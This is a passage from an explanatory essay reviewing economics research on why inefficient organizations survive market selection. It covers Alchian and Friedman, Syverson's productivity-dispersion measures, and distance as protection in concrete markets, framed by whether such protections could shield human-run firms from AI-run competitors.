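# Why inefficient organizations survive, and whether the same protections would help human-run organizations compete with AI-run ones

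## What market selection does and why it can be weak

Market selection is the process by which better-performing organizations gain customers and resources while worse-performing ones shrink or close. Economists have long given it as the reason inefficiency should not last, but some inefficient organizations survive for a long time. A concrete plant can use far more labour and machinery per cubic yard than the best plants in its trade and stay open for decades, perhaps because it is the only one within a short drive of its customers. A government agency with a poor record can outlast the officials who founded it, perhaps because its budget does not depend on what the public thinks of its work. Both circumstances are examples of protection, which is anything that lets an organization survive at a level of cost or performance that would ruin it under open competition.

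Economists and sociologists have long studied what protects inefficient organizations from competition and what ends that protection. A newer question is whether the same protections would help human-run organizations survive against AI-run ones, meaning organizations in which AI systems make the main operating decisions, whoever owns them. The question arose because some writers argue that competition would push out human-run organizations even if no AI system wanted that. If they are right, the survival of human-run organizations depends largely on how strong market selection is and what stands in its way.

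### The claim and the early doubts

The economist Armen Alchian gave the claim its modern form in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that although managers cannot foresee the results of their choices well enough to maximize profit, economists can still predict which firms will last. Profitable firms survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever the people in them were thinking. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by random roads, only one of which has gasoline stations. After a while everyone still moving is on that road, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. Similar reasoning applies when wages rise. Even if every businessman insists that he has not changed his workforce, the firms that happen to use less labour per machine have lower costs and survive more often, so the industry's average shifts towards less labour.

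The claim is weaker than it sounds, as Alchian knew. A firm has to beat only its actual competitors, so the fastest runner wins "even if all the competitors loaf", and an industry in which every firm is inefficient can stay that way. Luck can also keep a firm going for a very long time. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the French mathematician Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops only when the winner of the first toss has lost his lead. After ten years a little over a hundred pairs would still be playing, and after a thousand years, if heirs took over the game, about a dozen would. A firm's survival for a century is therefore weak evidence of efficiency unless we know how many firms started when it did. One inefficient firm may last a long time through luck alone, but an industry full of such firms needs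 another explanation.

Milton Friedman used the idea more boldly in a 1953 essay. Blume and Easley, in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), place him among the best-known defenders of the view that economists may assume profit maximization because natural selection among firms will produce it. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, contrasts him with Alchian, who expected winning firms to be better than their rivals but not necessarily profit maximizers. It also quotes an exception Friedman allowed. A business that fails to maximize its returns loses resources, and survives "only by the addition of resources from outside". Friedman made little of this exception, but it covers a great many real organizations.

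Blume and Easley find two explanations in the literature for how repeated losses eliminate a firm. A firm that finances itself from retained earnings, the profits it has not paid out, eventually exhausts them. A firm that relies on outside investors can't get more money from them, and they may withdraw what they have already invested. A patient bank or a government can interrupt either process.

Sidney Winter was among the first to check whether Friedman's argument works on its own terms. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, did this partly by building simple formal models of an industry. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalled that the conclusion was sensitive to assumptions on several key issues that Friedman had not mentioned. Hodgson (1994) noted in *Optimisation and Evolution* that the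 critique had never become as well known as Friedman's claim.

Winter and Richard Nelson later described a case in which the argument holds. In one model in their *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), prices stay fixed, every firm has access to the same technology, and firms grow by reinvesting their earnings. One kind of firm is then always the fittest and comes to dominate. But Nelson and Winter also noted that the decision rule that earns most can change with market conditions, and the growth of the winners changes those conditions. Blume and Easley followed this up in 2002 with a model in which prices respond to where capital goes. In their model, the process need not settle down, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

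Maximizing expected profit also does not give a firm the best odds of surviving. In Dutta and Radner's 1999 model, as summarized by Blume and Easley, owners choose each year how much to reinvest and how much to take as dividends. Owners who maximize the expected value of their dividends keep only a limited reserve in the firm, and eventually a string of losses exceeds it. A firm that keeps a larger reserve lasts longer but is worth less to its owners.

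These doubts concern the conditions under which selection favours efficient firms. How fast it works is a separate question, which Nelson (1995) came closer to addressing in *Recent Evolutionary Theorizing About Economic Change*. He pointed out that using selection to defend the assumption of profit maximization presupposes that an economy is usually close enough to equilibrium for the equilibrium to describe it well. Many evolutionary economists think instead that the industries they study are in continuing disequilibrium. New techniques and rivals keep arriving, and if they arrive faster than weak firms leave, there will always be some weak firms.

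### Measuring the weak performer

An organization's efficiency can be measured by its productivity, or output per unit of input. Labour productivity counts only labour as an input, as in tonnes per worker. Total factor productivity (TFP) counts all measured inputs together. In *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson 2012), these are labour, capital and intermediate inputs such as materials. Workers and mixer trucks can't be added directly, so economists usually weight each input by its share of total cost.

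Suppose two concrete plants each employ 10 people, and cement and gravel are free. Plant A has 40 units of machinery and pours 40,000 cubic yards a year, while plant B has 10 units and pours 16,000. Labour productivity is 4,000 yards per worker at A and 1,600 at B, a ratio of 2.5. If labour and capital each make up half of costs, combined input is the square root of workers times machinery, which is 20 at A and 10 at B. Total factor productivity (TFP), or output per unit of combined input, is then 2,000 yards at A and 1,600 at B, a ratio of 1.25. The ratio is smaller because most of the gap in labour productivity came from A's workers having four times as much machinery.

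If plant A sells its concrete for $100 a yard and plant B, which has no rival nearby, charges $150, a unit of combined input brings in $200,000 at A and $240,000 at B. Economists distinguish physical productivity (TFPQ), the quantity produced per unit of combined input, from revenue productivity (TFPR), the money received per unit. B's physical productivity is a fifth lower than A's, but its revenue productivity is a fifth higher.

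This matters because most studies have only revenue data. Statistical agencies rarely record prices business by business, as Syverson explains. He, Lucia Foster and John Haltiwanger therefore studied a few near-commodities for which physical output data exist, including cardboard boxes, white pan bread and sugar. Plants with high physical productivity charged lower prices, while plants with high revenue productivity charged higher ones. Earlier work linking revenue productivity to survival had thus confused efficient production with the ability to charge high prices. When the three economists separated the two, a shift in demand for a plant's product affected its chance of survival four times as much as a same-sized shift in its physical productivity. So a plant can be poor at production and still be fairly safe, even when its product is as plain as sugar.

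Low measured productivity does not necessarily mean bad management, either. Syverson, Michael Greenstone and John List followed American plants from 1972 to 1993. They found that when a county exceeded federal air-quality limits and plants in heavily polluting industries had to cut emissions, the surviving plants lost 4.8 percent of their TFP on average. TFP does not count the cleaner air as output.

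The usual summary for a whole industry is productivity dispersion, the spread of productivity among its producers. One measure of it is the 90-10 ratio, the productivity of the producer at the 90th percentile divided by that of the producer at the 10th. Syverson reports that this ratio is typically almost two for total factor productivity (TFP) in narrowly defined American manufacturing industries. Quick and strict selection would leave a much smaller spread.

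### A simple model of market shares

A small model adapted from the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how types spread through a population, gives a rough sense of how fast selection should work. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) derives the equation for two kinds of trader. If the capital of each kind grows at a rate equal to its fitness, the share *x* of one kind changes at the rate *x*(1 − *x*) times the difference in fitness. Dividing by *x*(1 − *x*) shows that the logarithm of the ratio between the two shares changes at a rate equal to the difference in fitness.

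For firms, let fitness depend on cost. Write *s* for a firm's market share, *c* for its cost per unit and *C* for the average cost in the market, and let each firm's share grow in proportion to how far its cost lies below the average:

growth rate of *s* = *k* × (*C* − *c*) / *C*

The number *k* expresses how strongly share responds to cost. With *k* = 1, a firm whose costs are 10 percent below average sees its share grow by about 10 percent a year, say from 20 percent of the market to 22. Now take two firms, A and B, with B the more expensive, and subtract one growth rate from the other. The average cost cancels from the top of the fraction, and what remains is

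yearly change in ln(*s*B / *s*A) = −*k* × (*c*B − *c*A) / *C* = −*k* × *g*

where *g* is the cost gap, the difference in cost per unit between two competitors as a share of the average cost. If *g* stays constant, the ratio of B's share to A's after *t* years is its starting value times e to the power −*kgt*. It halves whenever *kgt* reaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. With *k* = 1 and a gap of 5 percent, halving takes 0.693 / 0.05, or about 14 years. With a gap of 50 percent it takes about 1.4 years.

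| Cost gap | Years to halve, *k* = 4 | Years to halve, *k* = 1 | Years to halve, *k* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 14 | 55 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 6.9 | 28 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 3.5 | 14 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 1.4 | 5.5 |

If two firms begin with half the market each and are 5 percent apart in cost, the weaker one still has 10 percent of the market after 44 years when *k*, buyers' responsiveness, is 1. That is long enough for a manager to spend a whole career there. The cost gap and *k* affect the result only through their product, so a tenfold rise in either has the same effect, and a tenfold fall in one cancels a tenfold rise in the other.

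The result then depends on the size of *k*, which the evidence suggests is often small. Dosi, Moschella and Tamagni, in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth across US and Europe*, found only a weak relationship between productivity and growth among manufacturers in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Improvements in a firm's relative efficiency mattered more than its level, and selection was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms. Secchi (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, reported that differences in efficiency among Italian and French industrial firms led mainly to lasting differences in profit, with little or no effect on growth. Efficient firms, it seems, often keep higher margins instead of cutting prices to win customers from rivals. Errors in measuring productivity would also make its link with growth look weaker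 than it is, so these findings do not determine the size of *k*.

Using cost to represent fitness assumes that cost drives growth. *Levels of structural change* (2020), a study of Chinese industry that applies the same equation to firms' shares of output, points out that relative fitness is not directly observable. Without a further assumption such as this one, the equation only restates that firms which grow faster gain share. *k* also combines several different things, including how much of a cost advantage reaches buyers as lower prices, how readily buyers switch, and how much profit goes into expansion.

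The model also leaves out closures. A weak firm's market share shrinks forever without reaching zero, whereas real organizations close when their performance falls below an exit threshold, the level at which the people who control them give up. New firms never enter the model, and the cost gap stays fixed, although weak firms can learn. At one car assembly plant that Syverson studied with Steven Levitt and John List, defects per vehicle fell by more than 80 percent in the first eight weeks of production, and when the second shift started, it did better than the first shift was doing at that point. Learning of this kind would close a gap long before selection did. The gap may also widen, because a firm that loses customers has to spread its fixed costs over fewer sales.

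### What a protection changes

Some protections work on *k* by weakening buyers' response to cost. Wet concrete is expensive to haul, so a builder gains little from a cheaper plant far away. Brand loyalty and long contracts can have the same effect for other goods. If this is right, productivity should vary less where substitutability is high, meaning that buyers readily switch producers when prices differ. Syverson tested this prediction on 443 American manufacturing industries and found that those with more substitutable products had less dispersion in productivity and a higher median. Industries differ in many other ways, but his comparison of local concrete markets, where the product is the same everywhere, gave the same result.

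The same work suggests why a low-cost newcomer may take years to gain much market share. New plants in the near-commodity industries were technically more efficient than their established competitors but sold only a fraction as much. The sales gap closed slowly, mostly because the new plants invested in finding customers.

Another protection is having someone else cover the losses. Economists say an organization has a soft budget constraint when it expects this help, whether from a ministry, a parent company or a bank that keeps lending. Such an organization can stay open even if its costs are much higher than its competitors' and its customers leave, which is Friedman's exception for organizations that receive resources from outside.

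Owners and workers can also accept a lower return. A family content with half the usual profit will keep a business open at a profit that would lead a shareholder to sell up and invest elsewhere. A weaver who makes half as much cloth per hour as a mill hand can match the mill's labour cost per yard by taking half the pay. The workshop may then look competitive in its accounts, but the productivity gap remains and the weaver bears all of it through lower pay.

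Rules about who may enter a market, such as licensing requirements, import bans, and human-decision mandates, keep the cheaper competitor out, so buyers cannot switch to it. A human-decision mandate is a law or contract that requires a person, often a licensed one, to make or approve a given decision. Alchian's selection process still favours the best performers, but only among the firms the rules admit.

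Many protections belong under more than one of these headings. A modest import tariff leaves foreign firms in the market but narrows the price difference for buyers, while a high enough tariff amounts to a ban. A subsidy may cover last year's loss or lower next year's price. The headings are still useful because each kind of protection tends to fail in its own way. Cheaper transport can end a local plant's isolation without anyone deciding to end it. Support that covers losses ends when the payer can't or won't continue it, and low pay stops sustaining a trade once its workers find better options. Entry rules last until someone with the power to change them does so, or until buyers find a way around them.

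## Productivity gaps between American factories in the same industry

If market selection worked quickly, factories that make the same product in the same country would end up about equally productive. Syverson (2003), in *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion*, measured how far American factories were from that. He used the 1977 Census of Manufactures, which covers every manufacturing plant in the country, and sorted the plants into 443 industries using the government's four-digit industry codes. A typical industry at this level is about as narrow as saw blades. He left out about a third of the 300,000 plants because they were so small that the Census Bureau had estimated most of their inputs, and worked with the other 200,000.

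For each plant he calculated the logarithm of its TFP, which is the log of output minus the logs of labour, capital, materials and energy, each multiplied by that input's share of costs. He then compared the plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles of each industry, and the average difference was 0.651. Subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing, so

ln(TFP90) − ln(TFP10) = ln(TFP90 / TFP10) = 0.651

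TFP90 / TFP10 = e^0.651 = 1.92

The more productive plant got almost twice as much output as the less productive one from the same inputs. The standard deviation of the log difference across industries was 0.173, so an output ratio of 1.6 or 2.3 would not be unusual.

The size of the gap depends on the measure:

| Measure (1977) | 75-25 ratio | 90-10 log difference | 90-10 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
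| Value added per employee | 1.94 | 1.417 | 4.12 |
| Value added per hour | 1.92 | 1.391 | 4.02 |
| TFP, each plant's own cost shares | 1.56 | 0.986 | 2.68 |
| TFP, industry-average cost shares | 1.34 | 0.651 | 1.92 |

Syverson's two versions of TFP differ only in how they weight the inputs. One uses each plant's own cost shares, which allows for differences in technique between plants, but errors in a plant's reported costs then distort its weights too. The other uses industry-average cost shares, which removes some of the false spread caused by these errors but also some real differences between plants. The figure economists usually quote, 1.92, uses the industry averages, so it is the more cautious of the two.

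Labour productivity differs by more than four to one, partly because some workers have more machinery than others. The gap is also wider because Syverson measured output here as value added, which is sales minus materials, parts and energy. Suppose two plants use the same inputs, including $50 of materials, and one sells $100 of goods while the other sells $110. The second plant's sales are 10 percent higher, but its value added is 20 percent higher.

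In the model of market shares, even a productivity ratio of 1.92 eliminates the weaker plant quickly. If both plants pay the same for inputs and charge the same price, the weaker one's unit cost is 1.92 times the stronger one's. Setting the stronger plant's cost at 1, the average cost is 1.46 and the gap is 0.92 / 1.46, or 63 percent of the average. When buyers' responsiveness *k* is 1, the weaker plant's share relative to the stronger one's halves every 1.1 years and falls to about 0.2 percent of its starting value after ten years. Plants at the 10th percentile are ordinary members of their industries, so something in this calculation must be wrong. Buyers' responsiveness may be much lower than 1, plants that are weak now may improve, or the measured gap may overstate the real one.

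### Whether weak plants stay weak

A plant's productivity is a good but imperfect guide to its productivity a year later. Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2010, final version 2011) reports that regressing a producer's total factor productivity on its value the year before gives a coefficient of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. A plant that is 10 percent above its industry's average this year will therefore, on average, be about 6 to 8 percent above it next year.

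How much of a productivity gap remains after five years depends on why the coefficient is below one. Advantages and disadvantages may fade steadily, as competitors copy a good method or a new manager fixes a bad one. The coefficient would then apply again each year, so a log difference of 0.651 between two plants would shrink to 0.213 after five years if the coefficient is 0.8 (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), or to 0.051 if it is 0.6 (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08).

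The other possibility is that plants have fixed differences in productivity and that each year's figures also contain some noise, such as a breakdown or misreported hours. If fixed differences make up 60 percent of the variance, the coefficient is 0.6 after one year and still 0.6 after five. The expected ratio between two plants that start out 1.92 to 1 apart would then be:

| One-year coefficient | After five years, if gaps fade steadily | After five years, if gaps are fixed plus noise |
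|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | 1.68 |

A one-year coefficient can't distinguish between these cases, and real plants probably fall between them. The estimates also leave out plants that closed, since closed plants have no later productivity to record.

If productivity gaps between plants fade, the industry's dispersion can stay the same while the plants within it change places. To keep the spread constant, new gains and setbacks must account for 36 percent of the variance each year if the year-to-year coefficient is 0.8 (one minus 0.8 squared), and 64 percent if it is 0.6. Many of the plants at the bottom are then having a bad few years, and an owner who keeps one open may be making a reasonable bet on its recovery.

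Selection also weakens when productivity gaps fade. Suppose the 63 percent cost gap shrinks by a fifth each year. The weaker plant's total disadvantage over time then equals about five years at the full gap. At *k* = 1 it would still lose about 96 percent of its share relative to the stronger plant. At *k* = 0.25 it would lose a little over half and then stop losing ground. In the model, recovery therefore saves weak plants only when buyers are also slow to switch.

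### Which plants close

Low productivity makes a factory more likely to close. Syverson's survey describes this as one of the most robust findings in the literature, almost regardless of country, period or industry. But low productivity doesn't make closure certain, and other factors also affect the odds.

The survey includes a simple model of how plants with different productivity can coexist. A plant's profit is

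profit = *R*(*A*, *L*, *D*) − *wL* − *f*

where *R* is revenue, *A* the plant's productivity, *L* its labour, *w* the wage and *f* a fixed cost of operating. *D* stands for the state of the industry, including demand and the strength of competitors. Investors pay an entry cost before they know how productive their plant will be, and they go into production only if it will at least break even. The result is an exit threshold for productivity. Plants above the threshold can go on differing, because even the best plant can't profitably serve the whole market. Its costs rise as it expands, or it has to cut its price to find more buyers.

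High entry costs lower the productivity a plant needs to survive, because fewer investors enter the industry and weak plants face fewer strong newcomers. In Syverson's 1977 data, productivity varied more among plants in industries where entry cost more, as this predicts. But his measures of entry costs, fixed costs and how readily buyers switch producers together accounted for only about 10 to 15 percent of the variation in these productivity gaps between industries.

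Plants in this model differ only in productivity, but real plants also differ in how many customers they have and what those customers will pay. *Reallocation, Firm Turnover and Efficiency* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson, 2008) separates these differences from efficiency for near-commodities such as white bread. Suppose two bakeries each have fixed costs of $250,000 a year. The first bakes a loaf for 80 cents, charges a dollar and sells a million loaves, so it loses $50,000 a year. The second spends 90 cents on the same loaf, but supermarkets know it well and buy two million at $1.05, so it makes $50,000. Unless the first bakery finds more customers, it will close and the less efficient one will stay open.

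Demand mattered four times as much as physical productivity for a plant's survival. Foster and her co-authors concluded that revenue productivity, which mixes efficiency with price, had understated the effect of both efficiency and demand on survival. Because young plants charge less than established ones, revenue productivity also understates their efficiency.

This is consistent with Alchian's argument, which was about profits. Bread and sugar are unusually uniform products, and demand might protect inefficient plants even better where products differ more.

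### Management as an explanation

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output that measured inputs can't account for, so the cause of a TFP gap can't be identified from the gap alone. Economists have long suspected that management is a cause. Syverson quotes a passage from 1887 in which the economist Francis Walker attributed differences in profit to differences in employers' ability, down to their "thousand petty economies". Good data on management came much later, because production surveys rarely record what managers do.

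For a 2007 article, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen's team telephoned plant managers at more than 700 medium-sized firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany and asked about 18 management practices in operations, monitoring, targets and incentives. The questions were open-ended, such as how the firm promotes its employees, and the managers did not know the interviewers were scoring their answers. To check the scores, different interviewers called more than 60 of the firms again, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.73.

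Firms with higher management scores had higher total factor productivity (TFP), grew sales faster and were more likely to survive. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the score was associated with a 3.2 to 7.5 percent rise in TFP, or 10 to 23 percent of the TFP gap between firms at the 25th and 75th percentiles of TFP. Management, as far as a telephone interview can measure it, accounts for a modest part of the productivity gap.

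Management scores were higher where competition was stronger. They were lower in family firms whose chief executive had inherited the job as the eldest son, although family ownership was associated with better management. Bloom and Van Reenen used both facts to test whether management affects productivity or is only correlated with it. They looked only at the differences in management that competition and inheritance predicted, and found a larger effect on total factor productivity than in the simple comparison. The test assumes that competition affects productivity only through management. This is doubtful because competition can also close weak firms directly.

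In a randomized trial published in 2013 as *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom and several other economists paid consultants to introduce better management practices in randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms, and compared these plants with a control group. Productivity in the plants that received the help rose by 17 percent in the first year. The sample was small (28 plants in 17 firms), but random assignment makes it hard to attribute the gain to other differences between the plants. In logs, the gain is about a quarter of the gap Syverson found between American plants at the 90th and 10th percentiles of productivity in the same industry.

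The owners had passed up profitable changes mostly because they did not know about them or doubted the changes would be profitable. Competition had not driven out the badly managed firms, apparently because owners of well-managed firms had too little time to supervise more plants and so did not expand enough to displace them.

American evidence also suggests that supervision matters. Enghin Atalay, Ali Hortaçsu and Syverson studied firms that own plants at successive stages of production. These plants were more productive than their competitors, but almost half of the upstream plants reported no shipments to their firm's downstream plants. As Syverson explains, they think such firms exist mainly to share things like managerial oversight, which is harder for a weak plant to buy than a better machine.

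### Whether the gaps are real

Some of the measured gap must be error, since a plant that reports too few hours looks more productive than it is. Another flaw in the data hides part of the gap. Plants often leave questions unanswered, and the Census Bureau estimates the missing values. In the 2002 and 2007 censuses, more than 70 percent of plants had at least one estimated value among those needed for TFP. The Bureau mostly used methods based on averages, which make these plants look more alike than they are. When Kirk White, Jerome Reiter and Amil Petrin substituted estimates that preserved the natural variation, dispersion increased in most industries.

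Measuring productivity by revenue instead of physical output tends to make the gap between factories look smaller, because efficient plants usually charge less. Among factories making near-commodities, physical productivity varied more than revenue productivity.

Differences in the quality of inputs can make productivity gaps look larger than they are. If one factory employs experienced machinists and another employs beginners, counting only workers or hours makes the first look better run, even if its only advantage is more skilled labour. Fox and Smeets (2011), in *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?*, tested this with Danish records that follow every resident of the country for 21 years and link workers to their employers. In eight manufacturing and service industries, the average 90-10 ratio for TFP was 3.27. When they accounted for schooling, experience,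 time with the firm and in the industry, sex and the total wage bill, the ratio fell to 2.68.

Fox and Smeets describe this as an 18 percent decline in dispersion. A ratio of 1 would mean no gap, and measured from there, the adjustment removed about a quarter of the gap. Most of it remained by either measure. The effect was about half as large in manufacturing as in services, so the adjustment probably explains less than 18 percent of the gap between factories. The Danish ratios are not directly comparable with Syverson's 1.92 because Fox and Smeets measured output as value added, which widens gaps.

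They also collected arguments against treating the rest as error. Productivity gaps are about as wide in rich countries as in poor ones, where one would expect worse data. Random errors would not persist from year to year or predict which firms grow, export or close. These arguments are good evidence that real differences exist, but they do not show how much of a given ratio is real. Systematic errors can persist too, for example when a plant's books undervalue the same old machines every year.

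Fox and Smeets attributed the productivity differences they could not explain to things that firms can't easily buy, such as competent management, a good strategy or a legally protected advantage. Firms could close the gaps by hiring if skilled labour caused them, but if the gaps come from the organization itself, productive firms have to take business from unproductive ones for the industry to improve, which seems to happen slowly.

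### Dispersion since 1987

The Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics now publish regular figures on productivity gaps within industries. Their Dispersion Statistics on Productivity cover 86 manufacturing industries from 1987 to 2021. The Census Bureau's *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP)* added figures for shops in 2025, but the manufacturing series still ends in 2021. The summary tables in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *A Joint Project* compare plants at the 75th and 25th percentiles. Converting their average log differences into ratios gives:

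| Average 75-25 ratio | 1987 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| TFP, all plants counted equally | 1.59 | 1.70 |
| TFP, plants weighted by inputs | 1.58 | 1.63 |
| Output per hour, all plants counted equally | 2.34 | 2.60 |
| Output per hour, plants weighted by hours | 2.13 | 2.55 |

The gap has widened over these 34 years on all four measures, most clearly for output per hour and only slightly for TFP when larger plants are given more weight. Single years can mislead, partly because the sample of plants changes. With all plants weighted equally, the average TFP ratio reached 1.78 in 2008 and was 1.64 in 2019.

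The rise from Syverson's ratio of 1.34 for 1977 to 1.70 for 2021 does not mean that the gap doubled, because the newer statistics divide manufacturing into 86 industries where he had 443, and broader categories mix more kinds of product. Beverages, for example, include soft drinks, ice, beer and wine. Their ratio was 1.80 in 2021 and had been as high as 3.26 in 2000, while the ratio for makers of vehicle bodies and trailers was only 1.31 in 2021. The newer figures, like the older ones, also include differences in price between plants, because the statistics adjust each plant's revenue with a price index for its whole industry (Cunningham, Foster and colleagues, 2022, *Dispersion in Dispersion*).

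A wider gap may mean that selection has weakened, or that firms are trying more new things. Cunningham, Pabilonia and colleagues tested the second explanation on the same 86 industries in *Chaos Before Order*. In their account, an innovation attracts new firms, which experiment with different methods and so differ widely in productivity until the successful ones grow and the others close. The data from high-tech industries fit this sequence. After a two-year surge of new plants, TFP dispersion widened and TFP fell over the next two years, and then dispersion narrowed and TFP grew faster.

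In high-tech industries, some of the weak plants in any year's figures are failed experiments that have not yet closed. But only 16 of the 86 industries were classed as high-tech. In the others, a surge of new plants preceded a small slowdown in TFP growth, which came later than in high-tech industries, and growth did not recover in the next period. New plants were also becoming scarcer across manufacturing, which makes experimentation a less likely reason for the widening gap.

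## How local markets keep inefficient concrete plants open

Inefficient factories are safer in a segmented market, where buyers rarely switch suppliers because of distance, product differences or brand loyalty. In most industries several of these causes operate at once, so it is hard to tell how much protection each one gives. In ready-mixed concrete, distance is nearly the only cause, so Syverson (2004), in *Market Structure and Productivity*, used the industry to test whether inefficient plants are more common where rivals are farther away.

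### Why concrete is a good test

A concrete plant mixes cement, water, sand, gravel and additives and loads the mixture into a truck. The concrete starts to harden on the way, so long trips waste material. In a 1977 survey, plants shipped 94 percent of their output, by weight, less than 100 miles. Managers told Syverson that they preferred to deliver to sites within 30 to 45 minutes' drive. The United States therefore has hundreds of nearly separate concrete markets, and plants are much closer together in some than in others.

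Concrete plants make similar products. Syverson (2006), in *Prices, Spatial Competition, and Heterogenous Producers*, explains that nearly every plant has to make the full range of mixes because its customers can't order a special one from far away. Quality therefore differs more within plants than between them. The Census Bureau also records concrete output in cubic yards, so economists can measure physical productivity.

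### Plants, builders and distance

Syverson's model places builders evenly around a circular road, and each buys one cubic yard of concrete. As in the model from his survey, investors pay a setup cost before they learn how efficient their plant will be. They know roughly how many rivals to expect and how efficient those rivals will be on average, but not what any particular rival's costs are. Those who expect to cover a further fixed cost open at one of a set of evenly spaced points. Each plant then sets its price, and each builder buys wherever the delivered price is lowest:

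delivered price = plant's price + *t* × distance

Here *t* is the cost of hauling one yard one mile. A plant whose costs are a dollar higher does best to raise its price by 50 cents. It then earns 50 cents less on each yard and also loses some builders to its neighbours. Expected profit therefore falls as cost rises, and above a certain cutoff cost a plant is not worth opening. If *f* is the fixed cost and *D* is demand per mile of road, then

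cutoff cost = average cost of open plants + 2*t* × distance between plants − 2√(*tf*/*D*)

The middle term is the protection that distance gives. The last term shrinks as demand gets denser, because a plant with more customers per mile covers its fixed cost more easily, and that alone would help weak plants. But denser demand also attracts investors, who keep entering until expected profit just covers the setup cost. Plants end up closer together, so builders have more choice and margins fall. Syverson proved that, for a plant at the cutoff, this added competition outweighs the extra customers, so the cutoff cost is lower in denser markets.

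Suppose that in two towns the setup cost and the fixed cost are $100,000 each, hauling costs 50 cents per yard per mile, and a new plant's cost per yard is equally likely to be anything from $30 to $50. The towns differ only in how much concrete builders want per mile of road. Solving the model gives:

| | Sparse town | Dense town |
|---|---|---|
| Demand per mile of road | 2,000 yards | 8,000 yards |
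| Distance between plants | 16 miles | 9 miles |
| Cutoff cost per yard | $42 | $38 |
| Average price per yard | $44 | $38.50 |
| Average sales per plant | 32,000 yards | 72,000 yards |

A plant that makes concrete for $40 a yard would sell about 24,000 yards in the sparse town at a margin of $6 a yard, earning $43,000 after its fixed cost. In the dense town it would sell about as much, but at a margin of only $1.50 a yard, and would lose over $60,000, so its owner would not open it there.

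Cheaper transport has the same effect as denser demand, because the cutoff depends on *t* and *D* only through their ratio. If hauling costs in the sparse town fell by three quarters, its cutoff would also drop to $38. The model assumes that nobody can enter after seeing rivals' costs. But when Syverson simulated a version in which a newcomer could see them and open next to the weakest plants, the highest cost in the market still fell as demand became denser.

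### What the census data showed

Syverson tested these predictions on plants in the 1982, 1987 and 1992 Censuses of Manufactures. He divided the country into 348 markets, each a group of neighbouring counties linked mainly by commuting. His main sample kept the 665 combinations of market and year that had productivity data for at least five plants.

Syverson measured the density of local demand by counting construction workers per square mile. Counting concrete plants would be a poor measure, because their number depends partly on how tough the competition is. Construction firms buy 97 percent of ready-mixed concrete, so their employment tracks demand for it. But concrete makes up only 2 percent of their costs, so unusually efficient concrete plants are unlikely to cause a building boom. If density and productivity are linked, density therefore probably affects productivity rather than the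 reverse.

He compared markets one standard deviation apart in density, so the denser market had about four times as many construction workers per square mile. After he controlled for local income, education, housing and recent growth, the plant at the 10th percentile of productivity was about 9 percent more productive in the denser market, while the median plant was about 2 percent more productive. The plant at the 75th percentile is typically 1.32 times as productive as the plant at the 25th, but in the denser market it was about 1.26 times as productive. Plants in the denser market also sold about 30 percent more concrete. The productivity gain was largest among the least productive plants, as it would be if competition kept the weakest plants out.

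The result is more robust for weak plants than for average ones. Dense places may have other advantages, such as better suppliers or more skilled workers, so Syverson also controlled for total employment per square mile. The effects on dispersion and on the 10th percentile remained, but the effect on the median became too small to distinguish from zero.

On its own, density also explained only about 2 percent of the differences between markets in productivity dispersion and 6 percent of the differences in median productivity. Large productivity gaps between plants remain even where builders have several plants to choose from. Syverson suspected that concrete plants differ in ways he could not measure, such as the services they provide along with the concrete.

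His later study of prices supports the idea that distance protects expensive plants. The same fourfold rise in density went with a 6 percent fall in the highest price in a market, or about $3.15 a yard, but only a 1.6 percent fall in the median price. These were prices at the plant, so shorter deliveries can't explain why they were lower. Cheaper inputs can't explain it either, because the pattern held when Syverson allowed for the prices of cement, sand and gravel, and labour. Builders in sparse markets seem to pay part of the cost of keeping inefficient plants open.

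### Product variety and advertising

Syverson's comparison of 443 manufacturing industries extends the argument to other kinds of market segmentation. He used a product's value per pound to measure transport costs, because cheap, heavy goods are not worth shipping far. Values ranged from one cent to $150 per pound. Industries whose products were four times as valuable per pound had TFP dispersion about a fifth of a standard deviation lower and median TFP about 10 percent higher.

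Productivity dispersion was higher in industries that made a wider variety of products. Syverson had no firm prediction for advertising, because it may persuade buyers that identical products differ, as with brand-name bleach, or it may tell them about a better product. The data fit persuasion somewhat better, since dispersion was about a tenth of a standard deviation higher for each extra percentage point of sales that an industry spent on advertising.

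Transport costs, variety and advertising together explained 7 to 12 percent of the differences in productivity dispersion between industries. Industries more exposed to foreign trade had, if anything, more dispersion, which was the opposite of what Syverson expected. He suggested that foreign producers might target industries with many weak firms.

### Whether competition closes weak plants or improves them

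In Syverson's model a plant's cost never changes, so competition can raise productivity only by keeping weak plants out. He noted that competition might also force owners to run their plants better, and left open how much each effect contributed. Backus (2019), in *Why is Productivity Correlated with Competition?*, tried to separate the two effects in the same industry and census years.

Backus measured competition by the number of concrete plants per square mile. A very efficient plant can deter rivals and so make its market look uncompetitive. To avoid this problem, he used only the part of plant density that building permits and local road spending predicted. An increase in density of one standard deviation, or about 2.3 times as many plants per square mile, raised productivity by about 4 percent.

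He then treated each plant's productivity as

productivity = year effect + *β* × competition + plant's own quality

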